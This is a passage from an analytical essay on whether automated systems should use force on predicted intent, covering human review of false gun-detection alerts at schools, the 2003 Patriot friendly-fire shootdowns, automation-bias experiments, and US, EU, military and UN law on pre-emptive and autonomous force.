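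### Why a machine might do better

A machine can react faster than a person, but this matters mainly when it is responding to an observed act. If a man has raised a rifle at a guard, a reviewer who needs five seconds to study the video may approve the shot too late. When software predicts an attack that has not begun, there is usually more time to check. If the forecast comes three minutes early, there is no benefit to firing within milliseconds.

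Machines also feel no fear or anger. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, notes that robots do not get bored, lose focus or become scared. He contrasts two American cases. In Arizona, police officers under great stress shot and killed Daniel Shaver, an unarmed man who had not followed their orders exactly. In Virginia, two drones helped police capture an armed woman whom officers would probably otherwise have shot.

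The Virginia case supports keeping officers at a distance, which does not require autonomy. So does a 2016 incident, mentioned by Isaacs and colleagues, in which the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. A remote operator is in no danger and can take longer to decide. Sinclair acknowledges the opposing argument that distance makes people more willing to use force.

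Supporters of automation also point to racial bias in human decisions. In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues published experiments with a video game in which Black and white men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and players quickly chose whether to shoot. Players shot armed men faster if the men were Black and, when the time limit was tight, mistakenly shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. When Correll's team tested police officers in 2007, the officers showed a similar bias in speed but little bias in whether they shot. But in 2016 Lois James and colleagues used more realistic simulations and found that officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones.

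These experiments show that people make mistakes under time pressure and that race can influence those mistakes, but their results differ on the direction of the effect among police. Sinclair expects objective criteria to greatly reduce bias, though he also cites a warning that programmers can build their own biases into software. The Oakland simulation of predictive policing showed that bias can also enter through the records the software learns from. One advantage of software is that testers can run it on thousands of recordings and compare its errors across groups.

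Sinclair's general rule is that the more autonomous a police robot is, the less lethal its weapons should be. American courts judge police force by whether it is reasonable, and he thinks an autonomous device that used a Taser or pepper spray while working with a human officer would probably meet that standard. He would not allow autonomous robots to carry weapons designed only to kill, and he would ban all use of force by high-flying surveillance drones.

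Sinclair's conclusion depends on the assumption that the device's sensors and AI can make decisions on the scene at least as well as a patrol officer. If they could, there would be much less worry about mistakes, but someone would have to demonstrate this first. His robot also has a human partner nearby who can see the man and speak to him. An unattended gate has no such partner, so Sinclair's argument does not cover it.

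### What a reviewer adds to the detector

The value of approval depends on how well the reviewer separates true alarms from false ones. In the example of 100,000 passers-by, the detector raises 9.5 true alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones. The table shows the results if someone reviews these alarms before the weapon fires.

| Review | Attackers hit | Harmless people hit | Share of shots that hit an attacker |
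|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One careful reviewer, who passes 95% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| One deferential reviewer, who passes 95% of true alarms and 90% of false ones | 9.0 | 900 | 1% |
| Two careful reviewers in turn, whose errors are independent | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |

Compared with the detector alone, the careful reviewer spares 900 harmless people and misses, on average, only half an attacker more. This is a large improvement, but 11 of every 12 people hit would still be harmless. For half the people hit to be attackers, a single reviewer would have to reject about 99.1% of false alarms while still approving 95% of true ones. The deferential reviewer is also "in the loop" but barely changes the odds.

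The last row shows how much a second opinion can add if it is independent. If both reviewers watch the same blurred clip, they may well make the same mistakes, and the second would add little.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police surrounded a student, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because software had mistaken his bag of Doritos for a gun. He had been sitting with his teammates. The officers drew their guns and handcuffed him before they discovered the mistake. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said afterwards, as quoted by CNN.

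The software, Omnilert, searches images from the schools' cameras for guns. When it sends an alert, trained safety staff in the school system's central office either validate it and call the police, or cancel it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review it and cancel it |
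| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers recognised the error within about two minutes, but the police still came. The principal, who had received the alert only for information, did not know that the reviewers had cancelled it. According to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image of the student's hand. The investigators noted that someone zooming in this way on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds.

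Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people get alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. School officials told the investigators that principals had received in-person training, but supplied no attendance records.

The reviewers did well in this case, although it is often presented as a failure of human review. The Baltimore Banner reported that the system had produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If most of the alerts were false, staff rejected them at roughly the rate the imagined gate would need for half its shots to be right. The figures do not show how many of the remaining alerts involved real guns, or whether staff ever dismissed an alert about a real gun.

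The reviewers had a much easier task than judging intent, though. Whether a boy is holding a gun has a definite answer, which a clear picture can often show. No picture of a man walking fast towards a gate, however detailed, can show whether he will attack.

If the detector had been connected directly to a weapon, engineers could have made the cancellation disable the weapon, so that a principal who missed a text message could not restart the process. But this would have created a worse problem. The police at Kenwood searched Allen and found no gun, whereas a weapon that fired on the alert would have hit him at 7:04, before anyone had looked at the picture.

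The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it doesn't use race or sex and analyzes only a moving object. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with dark skin. Investigators would have to compare false alerts across groups of students to test for that. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not convinced by the finding. People in the system can add their own biases too, and Davis asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the students had been white.

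### False alerts that reviewers passed

In December 2025, human review failed to stop a false alert at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that software from the security company ZeroEyes flagged a student in camouflage who was holding a clarinet like a rifle. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms before dispatchers told him that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a musical instrument. He found the boy in the band room, dressed as a character from a Christmas film for a dress-up day.

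ZeroEyes says that trained employees review its alerts before the company sends them. It recruits people with military or police experience who are good at identifying guns, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder, denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send the police than not. He said school and police officials want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt".

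A plausible explanation for such decisions, given by Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, is that a reviewer will err on the side of calling an object a weapon when a computer reports a gun and seconds may matter. The reviewer may also expect far more blame for missing a real gun than for causing a lockdown. An earlier false alert from ZeroEyes, in 2023, reported a rifle at a high school in Clute, Texas, and the school locked down.

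Each check in such a system can be less strict because another check follows. According to an article from Tyndall Air Force Base, which uses ZeroEyes, the software sends an alert if an object even remotely resembles a gun, because a human will review it. The reviewer, also being cautious, passes on a doubtful alert because the police will check it. The police then arrive expecting a gunman because a trained reviewer has confirmed the alert, even though nobody has applied a strict test.

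Alaimo's standard is defensible when an officer makes the final check in person. The officer in Florida questioned the boy and took no further action. If the reviewer's approval had triggered an electric shock, no one would have checked again, and a fraction of a doubt about the boy's clarinet would have been enough to injure him.

Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security in Baltimore County* (2025) reports that a false alarm from Omnilert set off another large response in the county in November, but it is unclear whether reviewers had approved the alert. Reviewers also cannot correct the error when software misses a gun and sends no alert. In January 2025, a 17-year-old killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school's software had failed to detect his gun because he was too far from the cameras.

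### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In its semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews engaged eleven targets, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The aircraft were a British Tornado and an American F-18, and three airmen died.

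The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. The Patriot software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on missile types from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,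 so they had a poor picture of other air traffic. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Patriot crews were unlikely to delay because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but their training had not focused on false alarms. The Army's inquiry, quoted by Hawley, criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" and judged the Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites a briefing that said officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

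The reviewers in Baltimore County had about as much time as the Patriot crew, but they judged correctly. One important difference is that they could look at a picture, while the crew saw mainly a symbol that already included the computer's conclusion. The crew tried one independent check, but it gave the wrong result because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human step, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. Crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so any launcher made ready could fire at once. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to the F-18 and destroyed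 it.

In effect, the officer had approved a shot without knowing it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The case complicates the argument that approval ensures accountability, because approval identified a person to blame, but much of the fault lay with people who designed the controls, training and procedures years earlier.

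Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. The two shootdowns work out to one wrongful shot per 20,500 flights. If the Patriot engaged every missile that threatened a defended area, as the board reports, its likelihood ratio was about 20,500, compared with 95 for the illustrative detector at the gate. Even so, two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The likelihood ratio overstates the Patriot's accuracy because many of the flights never came near a battery.

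The board called for more operator control, but human control can also keep a defense system from firing in time. The Patriot destroyed eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot crews to fire only with its specific permission. Crews often don't have time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively took the Patriot out of use. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop.

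Automatic fire is much harder to justify for a gate system that predicts attacks by individual people than for ballistic missile defense. An unarmed person on foot moves more slowly than a missile and can do far less damage, and a guard can stop him and ask who he is.

### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour partly to automation bias, and stresses that it is hard to stay vigilant when nothing happens for long periods. A general who asked him to study the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better software could make operators less vigilant, because someone who has seen the system succeed a thousand times has less reason to check it the next time.

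Psychologists have produced similar failures in the laboratory. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events that needed a response. When the aid missed events, those students responded to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. The gauges showed both groups the same information, but the students with the aid had stopped watching them as carefully.

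Professional experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong automated suggestions, but does not remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

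In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to decisions about force. Volunteers saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After answering, they received random advice from an AI. They reversed their answer in more than half of the cases where the advice contradicted it, and their overall accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The volunteers were not trained operators. Someone unsure of a fleeting memory may also reasonably accept advice, but a person reviewing a blurred clip of a stranger would often be unsure too.

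The operator should tell the reviewer that fewer than 1% of the alarms at the gate are correct, so that the reviewer does not defer to the machine as if it were usually right. But a reviewer who then expects every alarm to be false may dismiss a correct one.

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm even when everyone obeys them. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the required oversight. The rules then make a faulty system look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. They also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the employee who operates it. Green would require an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all, and then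 to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

The Patriot cases fit Green's argument well. Hawley reports that officials have treated "positive human control" as requiring little more than somebody at the console, and that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Baltimore reviewers are a counterexample, since they rejected nearly all the alerts they saw. Together these cases support testing each arrangement before relying on it, regardless of what human oversight the law requires.

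### Conditions for useful approval

A reviewer needs information independent of the detector's conclusion. At the gate, this could be live video without a coloured box around the man, a second camera angle or, best of all, an intercom. The reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the risk score. Holbrook's volunteers answered before seeing the score and still changed their minds, so the system should also not fire if the reviewer's first judgement was no, unless something new happens.

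The reviewer also needs time to use that information. At one minute each, the roughly 1,000 alarms in the example would take about 17 hours to review, which one guard could manage over a month but not in a single shift. If the reviewer has not answered when the time runs out, the device should not fire. The Patriot's automatic mode fires unless an operator intervenes, which makes sense against a missile but not against a person who may only be lost.

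Reviewers need practical as well as formal authority to refuse the use of force. A refusal should disable the weapon for that alarm, and colleagues should need new evidence to reverse it. The Kenwood principal accidentally reversed a refusal without any. The employer should also investigate wrongful approvals as seriously as missed attacks. If reviewers can lose their jobs only for missing an attack, they will learn to approve doubtful alarms.

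Finally, the operator should measure how often reviewers refuse. In the example, the careful reviewer refuses 89% of all alarms and the deferential one refuses 10%, so the refusal rate would be enough to identify the deferential one. It would not identify a bored reviewer who refuses everything. To catch him, supervisors can mix in test alarms with known answers, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray images. If a reviewer rejects all of about 300 false test alarms, supervisors can be 95% confident that he approves no more than 1% of similar false alarms.

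Such tests are easy to build for gun detection, because whoever makes the picture knows whether it shows a gun. Testing a supervisor on predicted intent would be harder, because recordings of real attackers are scarce, a shortage that also hampers developers.

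## What the law says about force before an attack

Anyone who approves a shot at the gate, or sets a machine to fire without approval, needs a legal justification, and a prediction can sometimes provide one. In *Beckford v. The Queen* (1988), an appeal by a Jamaican police officer, the Privy Council in London held that a person about to be attacked need not wait for the first blow or the first shot. American self-defence law, police law and military rules also allow force before an attack lands, but they differ in how imminent the attack must be and in what the person using force must know.

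### Imminence in self-defence

Most American states let a person use force against an attack that is under way or imminent, if he reasonably believes he needs it to protect himself. The belief does not have to be correct. A guard who pepper-sprays a man for drawing a realistic toy gun usually has a defence, because a reasonable guard could have made the same mistake.

A high probability of violence does not by itself justify force in self-defense. Judy Norman's husband had beaten her for years and threatened to kill her, and in 1985 she shot him while he slept. In *State v. Norman* (1989), the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld her manslaughter conviction because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat. It described an imminent danger as one that a person must meet instantly and cannot avoid by calling for help from others or the law. Critics reply that the law had given her very little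 help. But she based her prediction on years of violence she had suffered, and no automated gate has comparable evidence about a stranger.

Whether an attack counts as imminent depends on the alternatives to force as well as the likelihood of the attack. If software predicts an attack three minutes ahead, guards can lock a gate, call the police or ask the person what he wants. An early prediction is a weaker justification for force than a later one because it leaves guards more options.

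The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, is slightly more flexible. It requires that force be "immediately necessary" on the present occasion, so when the defender needs to act matters more than when the attack will come. If a man at the gate announces that he will fetch a gun from his car, the shooting may be a minute away, but the guard may have no later chance to prevent it. The Code could justify stopping him now, even though a strict reading of imminence might not. However, the man in this example has said what he will do, which is much better evidence than a prediction system's score.

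The defender must also actually hold the belief. An owner who armed a machine last week has no belief about the man who walks up today. In the Ceballos spring-gun case, the California court refused to judge such an owner as if he had been present.

### What a reasonable officer would see

In 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, to buy orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious, as a behaviour detector might have, and stopped the car in which Graham was a passenger. Other officers arrived and handcuffed him, and during the encounter he suffered a broken foot, cut wrists and an injured shoulder.

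*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the main American test for police force. The Supreme Court held that judges must ask whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene, without hindsight. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. The Court sent Graham's case back without deciding whether the officers had used excessive force.

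In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that judges assessing an officer's use of force must look at all the relevant circumstances, with no time limit. An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, the officer jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and fired two seconds later, killing him. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds, but earlier events may make an ambiguous movement look either threatening or innocent. The Court left open how to treat an officer who helped to create the danger.

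*Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014) is the Court's main example of how far police may rely on prediction when they use force. A driver had fled from police for five minutes, at times at more than 100 miles per hour. His car was almost at a standstill against a cruiser, with its wheels spinning, and he put it into reverse before an officer fired. The Court accepted that a reasonable officer would have expected him to resume the chase and endanger others, based on the dangerous driving that the officers had just watched.

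A reliable score could be one of the circumstances an officer knows. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers searched him and found one, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the police had no reason to trust the claim about the gun. The Court suggested that a report of a bomb might need less support. Unlike an anonymous caller, a detector can have a tested record. If nine in ten of its alarms had proved correct, a court might well give the score weight. If fewer than one in a hundred had, as with the illustrative detector, an officer would struggle to show that relying on the alarm alone was reasonable.

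The court in *Barnes* repeated an earlier statement that no "on/off switch" determines whether force is reasonable. That statement concerns how judges review force, so it does not forbid a numerical threshold. But a gate that fires at a 90% threshold may lack information that would matter to a judge, for example, that the man had just left his child at the nursery next door.

Graham's test may not apply to a device that only repels people. In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), the Supreme Court explained that physical force counts as a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment if officers use it with intent to restrain, but not if they use it for another purpose. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that Phoenix police had not seized a crowd by dispersing it with tear gas. A person repelled by such a device might therefore have to show that officials' conduct "shocks the conscience", which is much harder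 than showing that it was unreasonable.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

The 2005 version of the US military's Standing Rules of Engagement lets commanders defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or the people and property they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", which gives soldiers more latitude than the North Carolina court gave Judy Norman.

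Soldiers are to judge imminence from all the facts and circumstances they know at the time, and a score could be one of those facts. The requirement that intent be "demonstrated" is harder for a score to meet. It suggests that a person must reveal his intent through an action, such as aiming a weapon, and matching a risk profile is not an action. The requirement has limited effect in practice, since soldiers at Afghan checkpoints saw a threat in the way ordinary families drove. When time permits, the rules also call for a warning and a chance to withdraw. Troops on security duty inside the United States follow separate rules, which are closer to those for police.

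| Source of law | What must be true before force | What a score could add |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | A person reasonably believes that an attack is under way or imminent | Support for that belief, if nothing milder would work |
| *Graham* and *Barnes* | Force is reasonable in all the circumstances, especially any immediate threat | One circumstance, as weighty as its record is good |
| Standing Rules of Engagement | A hostile act, or hostile intent that the person has demonstrated | One of the known facts, but not the demonstration |

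The last column is inference, because none of these rules was written with such software in mind.

### UN standards for less-lethal weapons

Human Rights Watch quotes two United Nations standards for police, which do not bind governments directly but influence courts and national rules. A 1979 code of conduct allows force only when "strictly necessary". The 1990 Basic Principles allow firearms mainly for defence against an "imminent threat of death or serious injury", and otherwise only against a few comparable dangers.

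Pepper spray is not a firearm, so the second limit does not apply to it. The Basic Principles encourage governments to develop less-lethal weapons, but call on them to evaluate the weapons carefully, control their use and minimise the risk to uninvolved people. Under the Principles, police should try non-violent means first, and anyone they injure should get medical help as soon as possible. Either condition would be hard to meet at an unattended gate.

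The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) is stricter about particular weapons. It advises officers to use hand-held chemical irritants only when they have reason to believe that someone faces an imminent threat of injury. It also warns against using them in closed spaces without adequate ventilation or a way out. Officers need not wait for an attack under this standard, but a man who has only ignored a loudspeaker does not obviously threaten to injure anyone.

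In a 2016 report on policing assemblies, UN experts Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai recommended banning autonomous weapons that need no meaningful human control, and using remotely controlled force only with great caution. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil rights, wrote in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons on assemblies if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. Unlike Heyns and Kiai's recommendation, this wording does not cover machines that can only injure.

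### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 would apply to an automated pepper-spray gate, because its definition of an autonomous weapon includes non-lethal ones. The 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies.

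Weapons whose operators select the targets are exempt from the senior review, so a gate at which a guard picked each target would not need it. The other exemptions resemble the permissions in the 2012 version, and none covers a machine that selects people, so an automated gate would need the review. The White House ordered a revision in 2026, which may change these details.

The directive offers less help to the commander who has to decide whether to switch the gate on. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) finds that the directive sets out how to get a weapon approved but gives limited guidance on using one. Deveraux also argues that humans always control autonomous weapons, because they design them and choose when and where to use them. That control is a good reason to hold the commander responsible for everyone the gate sprays, but it can exist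 without anyone having judged whether a particular man was about to attack.

### The EU AI Act

EU law restricts some predictions of crime even when no weapon is involved. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban exempts systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. This exemption would not cover a system that fires without human involvement.

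A European police force probably could not lawfully operate a gate that relies on a personal risk score like Chicago's. The law is less clear about a detector that analyses the man's walk. EU data law defines profiling broadly enough to include automated analysis of a person's behaviour or movements, but the manufacturer could argue that a hand inside a coat is a fact about what the man is doing now, so the forecast does not rest solely on a profile.

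Even if such a detector is legal, the Act probably classes it as high-risk, as it does software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control. Otherwise Article 14 does not require a human to approve every action, so a guard who only monitors the system might satisfy it if he had time to intervene.

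The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposal did not postpone the ban in Article 5.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not cover an army's gate, but it would cover the same gate if the army lent it to the police.

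### American state laws

State laws on armed robots mostly concern drones. A 2015 North Dakota law bars state agencies from authorising drones armed with "lethal weapons". The bill originally covered all weapons, and the narrower wording does not rule out Tasers or pepper spray. Vermont forbids anyone to put a dangerous or deadly weapon on a drone or to fire a projectile from one. Neither law covers a gate fixed to the ground, because it is not a drone.

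A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from an elected body, such as a city council, before they acquire certain equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles, pepper-ball launchers and microwave weapons. The law gives the public a chance to object to a device but does not specify when the device may fire. Under this procedure, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy in November 2022 that let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed their vote a week later after protests.

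### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The governments did not commit to a treaty, so the talks could still end in voluntary guidelines.

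Whether an accord on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would cover less-lethal weapons depends partly on how it treats the word "lethal". A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) did preparatory work for an accord between 2024 and 2026. Its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The description does not mention killing, and under a further clause a system still fits it even if someone can use the system in a way that only injures people or damages objects.

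That clause clearly covers an autonomous machine gun aimed at people's legs. It less clearly covers pepper spray, because a government could argue that the clause concerns only lethal weapons used without killing anyone, and that a device built to irritate the eyes is not a lethal weapon.

Shortly before the experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL:Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), the group's chair recorded a broader understanding. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that the wording depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or design purpose. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon defines non-lethal weapons by their design and primary use, so on the chair's reading, the Pentagon's label would not be enough to exclude a weapon. It remains unclear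 whether a device that kills only rarely is covered. Turkey stated for the record that the description was open to later changes and that the text created no new legal obligations.

The draft's safeguards, which include keeping a system within a defined area and being able to deactivate it in time, would do little to prevent a wrong forecast at a gate. A system bolted to the ground there, with an off switch in the guardroom, could meet both requirements and still spray a harmless man. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* notes that the chair's similar list from April 2026 does not settle how far an operator must be able to intervene.

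The CCW deals with armed conflict, so the word "lethal" hardly matters for police and private owners. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers peacetime policing. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, whether or not the weapons kill. Human rights law already applies outside war. Despite its title, the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that this law applies to autonomous weapons in general.

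### A pepper-spray gate under four owners

Suppose a gate sprays anyone whose estimated probability of attacking reaches 90%, without waiting for a guard to approve. A man walks up quickly with one hand inside his coat to get his inhaler, and does not stop when a loudspeaker orders him to. The estimate reaches 91% and the gate sprays him.

| Owner | Settled | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| American police | If the spray is a seizure, it must be reasonable in all the circumstances | A court would probably find it excessive, but might decide that driving him off was no seizure |
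| European police | They may not predict crime solely by profiling a person | Reading intent from his walk is high-risk and may be banned |
| US military | Directive 3000.09 covers non-lethal force | The gate needs senior review, and a score alone does not demonstrate hostile intent |
| Private owner | Ordinary limits on self-defence and defence of property apply | The owner cannot claim self-defence for a spray that nobody decided to use |

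An American court would have some guidance on police use of pepper spray. In *Young v. County of Los Angeles* (2011), a driver stopped over his seat belt refused to get back into his truck and sat on the kerb. A deputy pepper-sprayed him and hit him with a baton. A federal appeals court held that, on the driver's account, this was excessive because he had disobeyed an order but threatened nobody. The police would have a better argument in the case of the man at the gate, because one of his hands was hidden, but they would still have to explain why they could not have spoken to him first.

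The injured man might find it easier to sue the city than an officer. Officers are often immune from damages unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, and few past cases resemble this one. Cities do not have that immunity and are liable for injuries that their own policies cause. A 90% threshold set in advance for everyone looks very much like a policy, although that too is an inference.

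Pepper spray raises a legal problem when a military owns the system, because the Chemical Weapons Convention permits riot control agents such as pepper spray for law enforcement but bans them as a method of warfare. The United States holds that troops may use them in war for some defensive purposes that save lives, if the president has approved this in advance. A pepper-spray gate is probably lawful under the convention at a base in peacetime but might not be in a combat zone, even if its software were always right. A heat beam would not raise this problem, since it uses no chemical.

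The law for private owners varies most from place to place. In Britain, a civilian generally may not possess a device that discharges a noxious liquid or gas. California lets people buy and use pepper spray in small containers, but only for self-defence, so this permission would not cover a company that installed the gate to protect its stock.

If the gate used force only after the man swung at a guard, an American police department or a Californian owner would have a much stronger case, but the British owner would still possess a prohibited weapon.

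## Moral arguments for and against force on predicted intent

If the law makes guards wait until an attack is imminent, people will sometimes die whom earlier force would have saved. Suppose software correctly predicts that a man walking towards the gate will stab the guard in half a minute. A burst of heat now would turn him back. If the guard waits until the knife is out, he may be too late, or he may have to kill the man. In that case, early, mild force would be better for both of them.

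Katz (2022), in *Preempting Oneself*, finds something odd in the common intuition that people may not act against an attack they know is coming until it is far enough under way. If a stabbing is certain, it is hard to see why a guard's life should depend on whether the attacker's hand has moved. But this argument assumes the guard knows the attack is coming, and software can only estimate a probability. Anyone who uses the argument to defend automated force has to say how high that probability must be.

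### The threshold for force

Let p be the probability that a person would attack, and H the average harm that the weapon does to a harmless person, including the small risk of blindness or death. Let B be the net benefit of firing at a real attacker. B is the harm that the attack would have done, reduced to allow for the chance that the weapon fails and for the injury it does to the attacker. Firing gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so it does more good than harm when:

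pB > (1 − p)H

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The expected benefit of force exceeds its expected harm above a probability of 10% if B is 9 times H, and above 1% if B is 99 times H. In the example of 100,000 passers-by, about 0.9% of the detector's alarms were correct, which is below both thresholds, though only just below the second. Firing on those alarms would do more good than harm on average only if B were more than about 105 times H.

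A milder weapon lowers the threshold for firing. If a new device hurts a harmless person one-eleventh as much and stops attackers just as well, B goes from 9 times H to 99 times H, and the threshold falls from 10% to 1%. At 10%, the gate hits 9 harmless people for each attacker. At 1%, it hits 99. The total harm to harmless people is the same, because each of the 99 suffers one-eleventh as much as each of the 9 did. The formula therefore lets an operator fire a milder weapon at so many more people that the total harm to harmless people does not fall.

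A milder weapon may also stop fewer attackers. If it works only half the time, B falls from 99 times H to about 50 times H, and the threshold doubles to 2%.

One passer-by in 10,000 is an attacker in the example, so if B were more than 9,999 times H, the formula would also justify spraying everybody without using a detector, which few people would accept. Airport searches are a nuisance that passengers expect and don't work by hurting them, so they differ from the spray even though a defender might point out that they too involve every passenger and find very few weapons. If it seems wrong to hurt 9,999 harmless people to stop one attacker, even when the calculated benefit exceeds the harm, the formula must leave out something morally important.

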